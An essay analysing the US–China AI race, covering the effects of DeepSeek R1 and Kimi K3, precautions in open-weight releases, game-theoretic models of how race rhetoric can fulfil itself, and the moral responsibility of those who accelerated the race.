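On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history. The fall is closer to evidence that R1 eased the race, though people often cite it as proof that R1 intensified it. According to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, R1's popularity appeared to undermine the assumption that better AI requires ever more computing power. Investors who sold Nvidia for this reason were betting that companies would buy fewer chips.

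AI companies' later actions are better evidence. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* reports that Altman called R1 impressive and promised that "we will pull up some releases". The table compares his promise and other possible effects with what happened.

| Possible effect | What happened in 2025 | How far R1 explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier releases | OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, on 31 January | Hardly at all, since Altman had said in December that it would come around the end of January |
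| Lower prices | OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model for the first time and in June cut the price of a larger one, o3, by 80% | Probably in part, since R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much to use as OpenAI's o1, but AI prices were already falling |
| More spending | By 6 February, Alphabet planned to invest about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion | Unclear, since companies plan such budgets well in advance |
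| More openness | OpenAI published two open-weight models in August | Probably a good deal, since Altman said on 31 January that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source |

So R1 most clearly affected what OpenAI gave away. There is little direct evidence that it brought a particular release forward, although Altman's promise shows he wanted people to expect earlier releases. The spending figures at least rule out the idea that R1 persuaded the leaders to slow down.

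K3's launch in July 2026 had similar effects on markets. Shares in Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the leading AI chips, fell by 7% in a day. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens (pieces of text), compared with $50 for Fable 5. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that by October K3's successor cost $10, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Leaders clearly face cheap competition, but we can't tell from equal prices which company cut its price in response to the other.

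### Convincing governments that a rival is close

A release can alarm a government even if it doesn't change what OpenAI or Google does. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Nine days after R1's release, Hawley, who had criticised Meta in 2023 for carelessness, introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. In July 2025 the White House urged support for American open models in its AI Action Plan, partly because they might become global standards.

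Some supposed reactions to R1 came too early for it to have inspired them. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI two months before R1's release. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after the release, so they must have started planning it earlier. R1 may still have helped these ideas win support.

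K3 revived a dispute within the American government. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Axios report that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 renewed their efforts. Zhang writes for Chinese state media, which has an interest in making Washington look anxious, but the underlying report is American. A ban would not itself be racing, and it might even reduce the pressure on American companies by protecting them from cheap competition.

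Governments may also overestimate how close a rival is. Gordon reports that K3 surprised Dario Amodei and many others, who had expected such a model to take another six months. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. An official who read only that index might conclude that China had nearly caught up.

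Results on longer tasks are very different. Amazon (2026) tested its own open-weight model, Ergo, and several others on tasks that it keeps private so that nobody can train on them. On the longest, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13, Ergo scored 21, Opus 5.5 scored 60 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 73. Amazon is not a neutral judge, because it competes with Moonshot and has invested heavily in Anthropic, but favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap this large. How close a rival looks depends on the test, and a developer that advertises only its best results makes itself look more threatening than it is.

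Journalists increasingly describe open releases as moves in a contest. When Mistral, a French company, announced its Large 4 model in October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported it under the headline *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) described Ergo's release on 1 December as coming while the "US tech race with China" was heating up. Amazon emphasises speed, cost and customers' control in its announcement, but it also ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. That ranking matters mainly to buyers who want to avoid the Chinese model Kimi, which beat Ergo on several of those benchmarks. If companies now publish weights because a foreign rival did, they are racing to release open models.

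### More careful releases

Some developers have taken irreversibility seriously. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models for more safety tests because, he said, OpenAI could not take back the weights after release. OpenAI then simulated a malicious user by training the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. This was the right kind of test because anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model.

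Mistral published the weights of Large 4 about three weeks after previewing the model. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities were to test it in the meantime. But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%, so the published model was more capable than the one testers first received. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but that figure no longer applies once somebody modifies the model.

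Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

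The precaution was real but modest, since the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot's best defence is that hackers could already download DeepSeek's model, which did slightly better. This version of the replacement argument is unusually strong, because DeepSeek can't withdraw its weights either. Each irreversible release gives the next developer a better excuse. Each developer may add little to what is already available, but together they can make a dangerous ability available to everyone years earlier than it otherwise would have been.

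### Openness and the incentive to race

Defenders of openness argue that it prevents a few companies from controlling AI, which is what OpenAI's founders feared Google would do. It also lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings and check its developer's claims. Some experts considered the senators' letter to Meta itself a danger, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

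Another argument is that openness makes winning less valuable. Suppose a leader earns an extra $1 billion for each month that nobody can match its model. If free copies appear after four months instead of twelve, its lead is worth $4 billion instead of $12 billion, so it should be willing to spend less on getting ahead. But a shorter lead may also make it more urgent to win again, and the leader can respond by releasing models three times as often.

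The simplest model by Armstrong and colleagues can represent both sides. With a maximum capability *µ* of 2 and an enmity *e* of 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Suppose open weights let two more teams enter, and also halve *µ* because everyone starts from the same model and skill differences matter less. The safety level, *µ*/(*en*), falls to 1/(0.5 × 4), or one half, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%. But if openness also halves enmity, because the losers can download the winner's model and so have less to fear, the safety level returns to 1.

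The disagreement therefore depends on whether openness reduces fear as much as it increases competition. It might do so among companies, since a start-up that can build on Kimi has less reason to fear Anthropic. Between governments, openness seems to have increased fear, because American officials treated free Chinese models as a threat.

Thinner profits haven't slowed investment so far either. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that technology shares recovered from the R1 shock soon after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments of many billions. The argument holds only if investors lose patience for longer than that. It may still prove right, but a company can't defend a release in 2023 or 2025 by saying that the race has since calmed down.

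### Who is to blame for a misread price

Much of the alarm about R1 came from the belief that DeepSeek had built it for about $6 million. The figure comes from a December 2024 paper on V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. According to the paper, this total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that further training at $294,000.

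Many people compared this figure, which covered only part of DeepSeek's costs, with everything that American companies spend on AI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* said that DeepSeek's R1 paper had revealed a training cost far below that of o1, but the January version of the paper gave no cost. Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly what one would expect if the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold each year. He had an interest in playing down a competitor, but the caveat in the V3 paper supports him.

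People who state a true figure along with its limits are not usually to blame when others drop the limits. They might be if they expected the mistake and hoped to profit from it, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek did. The figure had been public for a month without moving markets, so DeepSeek's staff had little reason to expect a crash. It is fairer to criticize DeepSeek for saying almost nothing in public once the mistake had spread, when it could have issued a short correction and lost only some admiration. Journalists and investors who repeated the figure without reading the paper are more at fault than DeepSeek.

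This defence covers only part of the reaction. Investors who took the figure at face value expected less demand for chips, which would have slowed the race if they had been right. The misreading was more dangerous in government, where an official who believed that China could match o1 for $6 million would have overestimated how fast it could advance. But R1 did perform about as well as o1, which OpenAI had fully released only the month before, and DeepSeek was giving R1 away. Those facts alone gave OpenAI reason to hurry. DeepSeek could have foreseen that, and it can't blame that part of the reaction on people misreading the figure.

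## Responsibility for words: calling US–China competition an arms race

DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American officials partly because many of them already believed that the United States was in a race with China. Politicians, executives and essayists had been telling them so for years. Their warning was useful if the race was real, but if it wasn't, they may have helped to start one, because a government that thinks it is in a race will speed up, and its rival will notice and may do the same.

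### How a description can make itself true

Suppose officials in country A announce that country B is racing to build AGI. B isn't, but A's government believes them, spends more and loosens its safety rules. B's government sees this, decides it can't wait, and starts its own AGI programme. That programme isn't evidence that the announcement was true when it was made, because the announcement helped to cause it, but A's officials can now point to it and say they were right all along.

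Whether this happens depends on what each country wants. In the invented example below, each country either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each country does best by copying the other, so the game has two stable outcomes (Nash equilibria). Either both countries hold back, which both prefer, or both race. Game theorists call this a trust game or stag hunt.

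If A thinks B will race with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) from holding back and 2(1 − *p*) + *p* from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is below one half. At 40%, A expects 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. If a speech then persuades A's government that the chance is 60%, and nothing else changes, the figures become 1.2 and 1.4, so A races.

B can start racing without believing anything false. B knows that it isn't racing, but once it learns that A thinks B is racing, it should expect A to race, and then its best reply is to race too.

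Words matter less in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one in *Against racing to AGI* to represent the view they oppose. Racing alone is worth 4 in their version, and racing together is worth 2. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a speech about the rival's intentions makes no difference. But a speaker can still do harm by persuading a government that it faces a prisoner's dilemma when it is really in a trust game, for example by exaggerating what the winner will get.

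Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the value of racing together to 1, because they think a race would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. They cut the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner might get less than people expect. A country slightly behind in AI may still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. On the new figures, racing is slightly better for A unless it is certain that B will hold back. They warn against relying on the exact numbers. Their case is much stronger if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, which is plausible if the country that races might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack.

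*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models when each kind of game applies. Two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other won't. A pause is harder to sustain when the winner's prize is bigger or when it is more certain that superintelligence is possible. So a speaker can push a government towards racing without mentioning China's intentions, by insisting that superintelligence is certain to come, that China is close behind and that the winner will take everything.

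### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best players of Go, which the Chinese have played for more than 2,500 years. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI later told The New York Times that the match had been a sort of Sputnik moment for China, comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. That July the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

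Nobody at DeepMind had called China a rival, so the company's Go match shows that a demonstration, like a speech, can provoke a government. The match was probably not decisive, though, because Chinese scientists had already been pressing for a national programme.

The plan is good evidence that China's government wanted to compete. A slide by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, quotes the aim of building "China's first-mover advantage". But the government was planning for factories, hospitals, policing and defence. Wanting to lead an industry by 2030 is different from trying to build AGI before the United States does.

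Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to China to this plan. Some companies quickly made use of these fears. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* recounts a report that from 2017 Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said he had "heard things". An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

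### From export controls to "Winning the Race"

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for competition with China. It recommended spending five times as much on military AI and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. The evidence about China was mixed then. A state-backed institute in Beijing had announced an enormous language model, WuDao 2.0, but the government was also punishing some of the country's largest technology companies for abusing their power.

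In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern with preventing anyone from misusing AI had narrowed to China. The controls gave China's government a good reason to want its own chips, whatever it thought about AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the result a "snowball effect", in which American restrictions and Chinese responses make each other worse.

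After ChatGPT, AGI became the supposed goal of the race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. That October Dario Amodei proposed that democracies scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals chips. A month later the congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program".

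In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) quotes President Trump boasting in his speech at the launch that "America is the country that started the AI race."

By then the meaning of "race" had partly changed. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions, which would be strange in a race to build a decisive weapon. A contest to sell chips and software is much less dangerous than a race to AGI, but officials used the same word for both.

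### What China was pursuing

Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They found that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The leaders mainly wanted AI to bring economic growth, which they hoped to get by spreading existing systems through industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used China to justify it.

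Later documents mostly support this. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer also reports that the government had not tried to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

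Some evidence, however, supports calling the competition an arms race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a report that Chinese officials had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called on China to gain a competitive edge in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's head has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A government can also keep a project secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

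Much of the case that China isn't racing comes from a small circle of writers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the paper Transformer based its account on, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. But Transformer also quotes independent specialists such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who says that China's leaders have long asked what AI can do for their goals over the next five years. The evidence suggests that China's companies are competing hard, some of them for AGI, while its government wants to lead in AI but has no visible crash programme to build AGI first.

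### What the critics say the words have done

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about talk of an AI race. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitious plans, but worried that it would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They suggested instead describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

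Ó hÉigeartaigh is harsher in his later work, where he calls the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" constructed and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. He also warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first head of global policy, uses the same phrase in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues argued that China did not yet seem to be racing but might feel compelled to if the story took hold.

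If Americans have been announcing this race since 2017 and China's government still isn't racing to AGI, calling it a race may have less effect than these critics fear.

One answer is that only half of the loop has happened so far. Race talk has certainly affected American policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) describes how politicians and companies use it to argue that any rule that slows AI down helps China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Abiri thinks the argument fails even if beating China is all that matters, because leads in AI are too short to be worth the permanent loss of safety rules. He cites figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

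There are also signs of an effect inside China. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", and an official in Beijing could easily use that line against them. This is one remark at one meeting, but it describes how A's speeding up leads B to speed up.

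On the other hand, talk of a race hasn't prevented diplomacy. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, and was later reported to be leading preparations for official talks with China. In September 2026, the month Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that both countries should keep AI under human control. In a trust game even vague promises can help, but much more so if each side can check that the other is keeping them.

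### The case for sounding the alarm

The United States and China are rivals, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't deny it. If China might gain a dangerous lead, the people who say so are doing their job.

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argues that a dictator with that advantage might never lose power. He accepts that American laboratories were well ahead in 2024, but thinks China could catch up by stealing their algorithms and building data centres faster, since in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thinks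 a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, can stop for six months to check its systems.

He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI" and urged Americans to assume that it would, but he did not claim that China was already racing. His best defence is that the party would notice AGI without his help, since nobody could overlook trillion-dollar data centres. This is the replacement argument applied to words. It is fairly convincing as a defence of the essay but less so as a defence of the policy, because he was urging Americans to build those data centres. Richard Hanania raised the obvious worry in the title of his reply, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* adds that China's leaders may act pre-emptively if they come to take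 the threat of Western domination seriously.

But someone can warn about China without calling for a race. If the danger is that Chinese spies will steal American models, the remedy is to guard the models better, which Aschenbrenner also recommended. Better security protects the American lead without giving China much new reason for fear.

A speaker should also be more certain than a listener who only has to decide what to believe. Suppose, in the trust game above, that there is a 60% chance that B is already racing. If B's choice is fixed, A does better to race, with an expected payoff of 1.4 instead of 1.2. But suppose a speech makes A race, and this makes B race if it isn't already. A then gets 1 for certain, which is less than the 1.2 it could expect without the speech. With these payoffs, the warning helps A only if the chance that B is already racing is above two-thirds. If the chance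 is between one half and two-thirds, a sincere warning that is probably true lowers both countries' expected payoffs.

### The missile gap

Americans have made this kind of mistake before. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares the supposed AI race with fears in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. In 1958, the year after Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years. Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" that August and campaigned on it in the 1960 presidential race. In September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, intelligence officials cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union seems to have had about four, while the United States had several dozen.

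The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, by then far behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning.

This looks very much like the loop from A to B and back, but the false alarm can't explain all of it. The US Air Force wanted a large missile force anyway, and retreating over Cuba gave Soviet leaders another reason to build one.

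### What a speaker is answerable for

Speakers are responsible first for whether their claim is true, which depends on what they lead people to believe. "China is racing" is true if it means that Chinese companies compete hard or that the government wants to lead the industry, but no good public evidence supports it if it means that the government has a crash programme to build AGI first. Someone who has evidence only for the milder claims but knows that listeners will hear the stronger one is misleading them. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that some people may pick up the phrase "AI race" from transhumanists, who hope technology will transform humanity, and repeat it without considering what it implies.

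A false claim may be excusable if the evidence for it was good. In 1958 the missile gap was a reasonable fear. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did, and its leader Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1960 the excuse was weaker, but President Eisenhower was partly at fault because he kept secret the spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap. People who know that an alarm is false and could safely correct it share responsibility for what it causes. Aschenbrenner set out his evidence about chips and electricity so that readers could check it. If the reports about Altman are accurate, he made a far more specific claim in 2017 without any evidence.

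Speakers are also responsible for the uses of their words that they could have foreseen. Kennedy wanted more missiles and got them, whereas a laboratory leader who warns about China may want only export controls. But by 2024 anybody could see that companies were using the same warning to oppose safety rules. In its advice to the White House in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Speakers can't control what others do with a true warning, but they can say which policies it doesn't support. China's leaders would still be to blame for their own recklessness, but that would not excuse an American who had carelessly provoked it.

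Finally, it matters whether a speaker gains from being believed. Senator Stuart Symington, another leading proponent of the missile gap claim, got some of his figures from an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. When Alexandr Wang told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, he ran Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon. Lawfare reported that when Aschenbrenner published his thesis, he was raising money for an investment fund based on it. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

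People with an interest in a conclusion should check their evidence more carefully than a disinterested person would, and they have less of an excuse if they turn out to be wrong. Their interest doesn't make the conclusion false, since people who believe that AGI is coming will naturally invest in it. The same standard applies to those who play the rivalry down, such as Nvidia, which calls export controls misguided and would like to sell China more chips.

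## How much blame, and what it requires

Someone who profits from a false alarm about China has less of an excuse than someone who doesn't, but money is only one consideration. A verdict on anyone accused of starting or intensifying a race depends mostly on six things:

- how much acceleration, or pressure on safety, they should have expected at the time
- how clear the warnings were
- what they were trying to achieve
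- what else they could have done
- what precautions they took
- how they behaved afterwards

If we score each factor and multiply the scores, the result depends on the numbers we choose, because "low", "medium" and "high" only put cases in order. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, two mediums (4) outweigh a high and a low (3), but with 1, 2 and 5, the high and the low outweigh the two mediums by 5 to 4.

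Multiplying also makes the total zero whenever any one factor is zero. A founder who tried to panic his rivals into carelessness would come out blameless if nobody would ever take him seriously. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes a formula that avoids this for people who contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. Their blameworthiness is (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *P*), where *R* is their responsibility for what they did, *B* is the badness of the wrong, *C* is the size of their contribution and *P* is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who contributes nothing but shares the purpose still gets a score of *R* × *P*, and only *R* can bring the total to zero by itself.

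Even this formula would be hard to extend to all six factors, because they overlap. For example, a clear warning raises the acceleration that a founder should have expected, so scoring both counts the warning twice. Later conduct poses a different problem, because it can't make a past decision worse but is evidence of why someone made it.

### A broken promise with a good result

People also disagree about what the factors are for. Suppose three laboratories promise one another to hold back their new models until the summer. In March one founder breaks the promise. Her launch makes the others hurry, which adds two percentage points to the risk of a serious accident. She correctly expects that the launch will also prompt a safety law that lowers the risk by three points.

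A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will say that she did the right thing because the world is one percentage point safer. Someone who puts duties first will object that she broke her word and endangered people without their consent. A large enough benefit might justify that, but one percentage point may not.

If she did act wrongly, it is still unclear how much the law counts in her favour. Hurka's *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* compares two ways of measuring how serious a wrong is. The first considers only the strength of the duty the act violates. The second subtracts the strength of any duty the act fulfils. Suppose act A violates a duty of strength ten and fulfils one of strength six, while act B violates a duty of strength six and fulfils one of strength one. Act A is worse on the first measure (ten against six), but act B is worse on the second (five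 against four).

Hurka thinks subtracting is right when someone merely fails to do enough good. A man who saves six people from drowning when he should have saved ten deserves some credit for the six. Subtracting seems less plausible when someone does something nobody may do. A doctor who kills a homeless person and uses the victim's organs to save five patients seems hardly less guilty for having saved them. The founder's broken promise is much less serious than murder, but if it is the same kind of wrong, the law excuses her less than a consequentialist would think.

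A judgment of her character depends on why she did it. She is well-meaning but hard to trust if she wanted the law, and much worse if she wanted a bonus and didn't care about accidents, although the results are the same.

These approaches work best together for judging blame. As Hurka notes, many philosophers think that blame depends on how serious the wrong was and on the person's state of mind, including their motives and whether they were at fault for not knowing better. So results and duties help settle whether the founder did wrong, and how badly, while her character affects how much we should blame her.

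### Five decisions compared

The table grades five decisions by how strongly each factor counts against the people who made them, so "High" for precautions means they took too few. Meta's LLaMA represents open-weight releases, and Aschenbrenner's essays represent public calls to beat China.

| | DeepMind's sale (2014) | OpenAI's founding (2015) | ChatGPT's launch (2022) | LLaMA (2023) | Aschenbrenner's essays (2024) |
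|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected acceleration | Medium: Google's rivals were likely to respond | High: the plan was to build AGI before Google | Low: staff expected little attention | Medium: a leak would help followers | Disputed: officials might have raced anyway |
| Warnings | High: Legg had predicted an arms race | High: Musk and Altman had praised a book that discussed races | Medium: OpenAI's charter mentioned a race, but earlier chatbots had flopped | Medium: a leak was easier to foresee than a race | High: critics had warned about race talk since 2018 |
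| Aim | Low: the founders wanted resources for research | Disputed: fear of a monopoly, mixed with ambition | Medium: OpenAI wanted feedback and to beat a rumoured rival | Low: Meta wanted to help researchers | Disputed: he feared dictatorship but was raising a fund |
| Better alternatives | Medium: other investors existed, but DeepMind might have fallen behind | High: the founders could have worked with DeepMind or pressed for regulation | High: OpenAI could have waited until March | High: Meta could have kept the model on its own servers | High: he could have urged better security without a build-up |
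| Lack of precautions | Low: the founders secured an ethics agreement | High: they announced no plan for avoiding a race | High: nobody told the board | High: Meta's vetting was reportedly minimal | Medium: he set out his evidence but did little to prevent misuse of it |
| Later conduct | Medium: Hassabis sought independence, then raced eagerly | High: OpenAI sought billions, and Musk founded another laboratory | Medium: OpenAI kept racing but published GPT-4's risks | Medium: Meta soon published a stronger model | Medium: his fund invests in the build-up |

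The last grade is partly based on *What just happened?*, which reports that Aschenbrenner's fund put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. We would also expect this investment if Aschenbrenner believed his own essays, so the grade is not high.

We can rank some of these decisions without weighting the factors. OpenAI's founding is at least as bad as DeepMind's sale and LLaMA on every factor, whatever we conclude about the founders' aims. It is at least as bad as ChatGPT's launch and Aschenbrenner's essays too, unless OpenAI's founders had better aims. Most of the other comparisons depend on the weights. For example, ChatGPT and LLaMA differ only in that OpenAI had the worse aim and Meta had more reason to expect acceleration.

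Some of the grades are easy to dispute, and changing them can change the ranking:

| Change | Possible reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's expected acceleration rises to medium | OpenAI had itself hurried because of a rumour | ChatGPT's launch becomes at least as bad as LLaMA on every factor |
| The essays' expected acceleration becomes medium or high | Officials needed persuading | The essays become at least as bad as DeepMind's sale on every factor |
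| The sale's lack of precautions rises to high | An ethics board could not calm Google's rivals | The sale draws roughly level with LLaMA |
| OpenAI's alternatives fall to medium | DeepMind might not have listened, and regulation was unlikely | The founding no longer ranks first regardless of the weights |

Accepting the argument for founding OpenAI would be a larger change. If its founders had good reason to think that a competitor would make AGI safer overall, they were right to found it, and we could blame them only for doing so carelessly.

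The grades also treat each group as one person. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the degree of someone's blame from its scope, the range of things they are to blame for. They argue that the scope widens when people share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge of what is going on. OpenAI's founders planned the laboratory together, so each may be to blame for more of what the others did than a rival company would be. But the degree depends mostly on what each person controlled, and a founder who argued for caution deserves less blame than one who argued for speed.

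### What people owe without being at fault

Some people helped cause the race without doing anything wrong. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT or the reaction to it. But it would be natural for them to feel worse about the race than a bystander does. Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and the standard example is his lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

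*Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* describes a puzzle about agent-regret. Nick, a museum visitor, trips on his shoelace, falls down the stairs and smashes some valuable Chinese vases. If he reproaches himself, we tell him it wasn't his fault. If he feels nothing in particular, we think less of him, although he has only reached the conclusion we would have urged on him. The paper resolves this by treating agent-regret as part of a social practice for coping with bad luck. On this view, it is a mistake to use the standards for blame to judge whether Nick deserves to feel bad.

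Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, distinguishes three things that "taking responsibility" can mean: accepting fault, taking on new obligations, and fulfilling obligations one already has. In one example, Alex's teenage daughter commits an armed robbery. He didn't encourage her and was not a bad parent, so he has no fault to accept. But Goetze thinks he already ought to apologise to the victims and try to help them, because he is her father. The philosopher David Enoch thinks Alex has these obligations only once he takes them on, but that he does wrong if he refuses to.

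Goetze argues that such obligations are stronger the more closely someone's identity and actions are tied to what happened. They can also fade, as a citizen's might after decades abroad. A founder who still runs an AI company is in much the same position as the parent of a teenager, while a researcher who spent a year there a decade ago is more like the citizen abroad.

Apologising for a race does not undo it. *Apology as Self-Repair* (2018) argues that an apology can help people distance themselves from harm they never intended, but this mostly benefits the person who apologises. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond to accidental harm without blaming anyone. AI companies could similarly pay for independent safety research without having to admit wrongdoing.

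People who were at fault owe more. They should admit it, explain what went wrong and behave differently, even if that puts them at a disadvantage. A company can't make amends just by building a safer and more powerful model, since it wanted to do that anyway.

### Explaining a decision before and after

In *What just happened?*, Ngo asks people who influenced the race to discuss publicly what they did and what they should have done. He wants each of us to judge how sincere their explanations are, and then decide whom to work for and fund. He doesn't want a tribunal, because he thinks no institution is reliable enough to run one.

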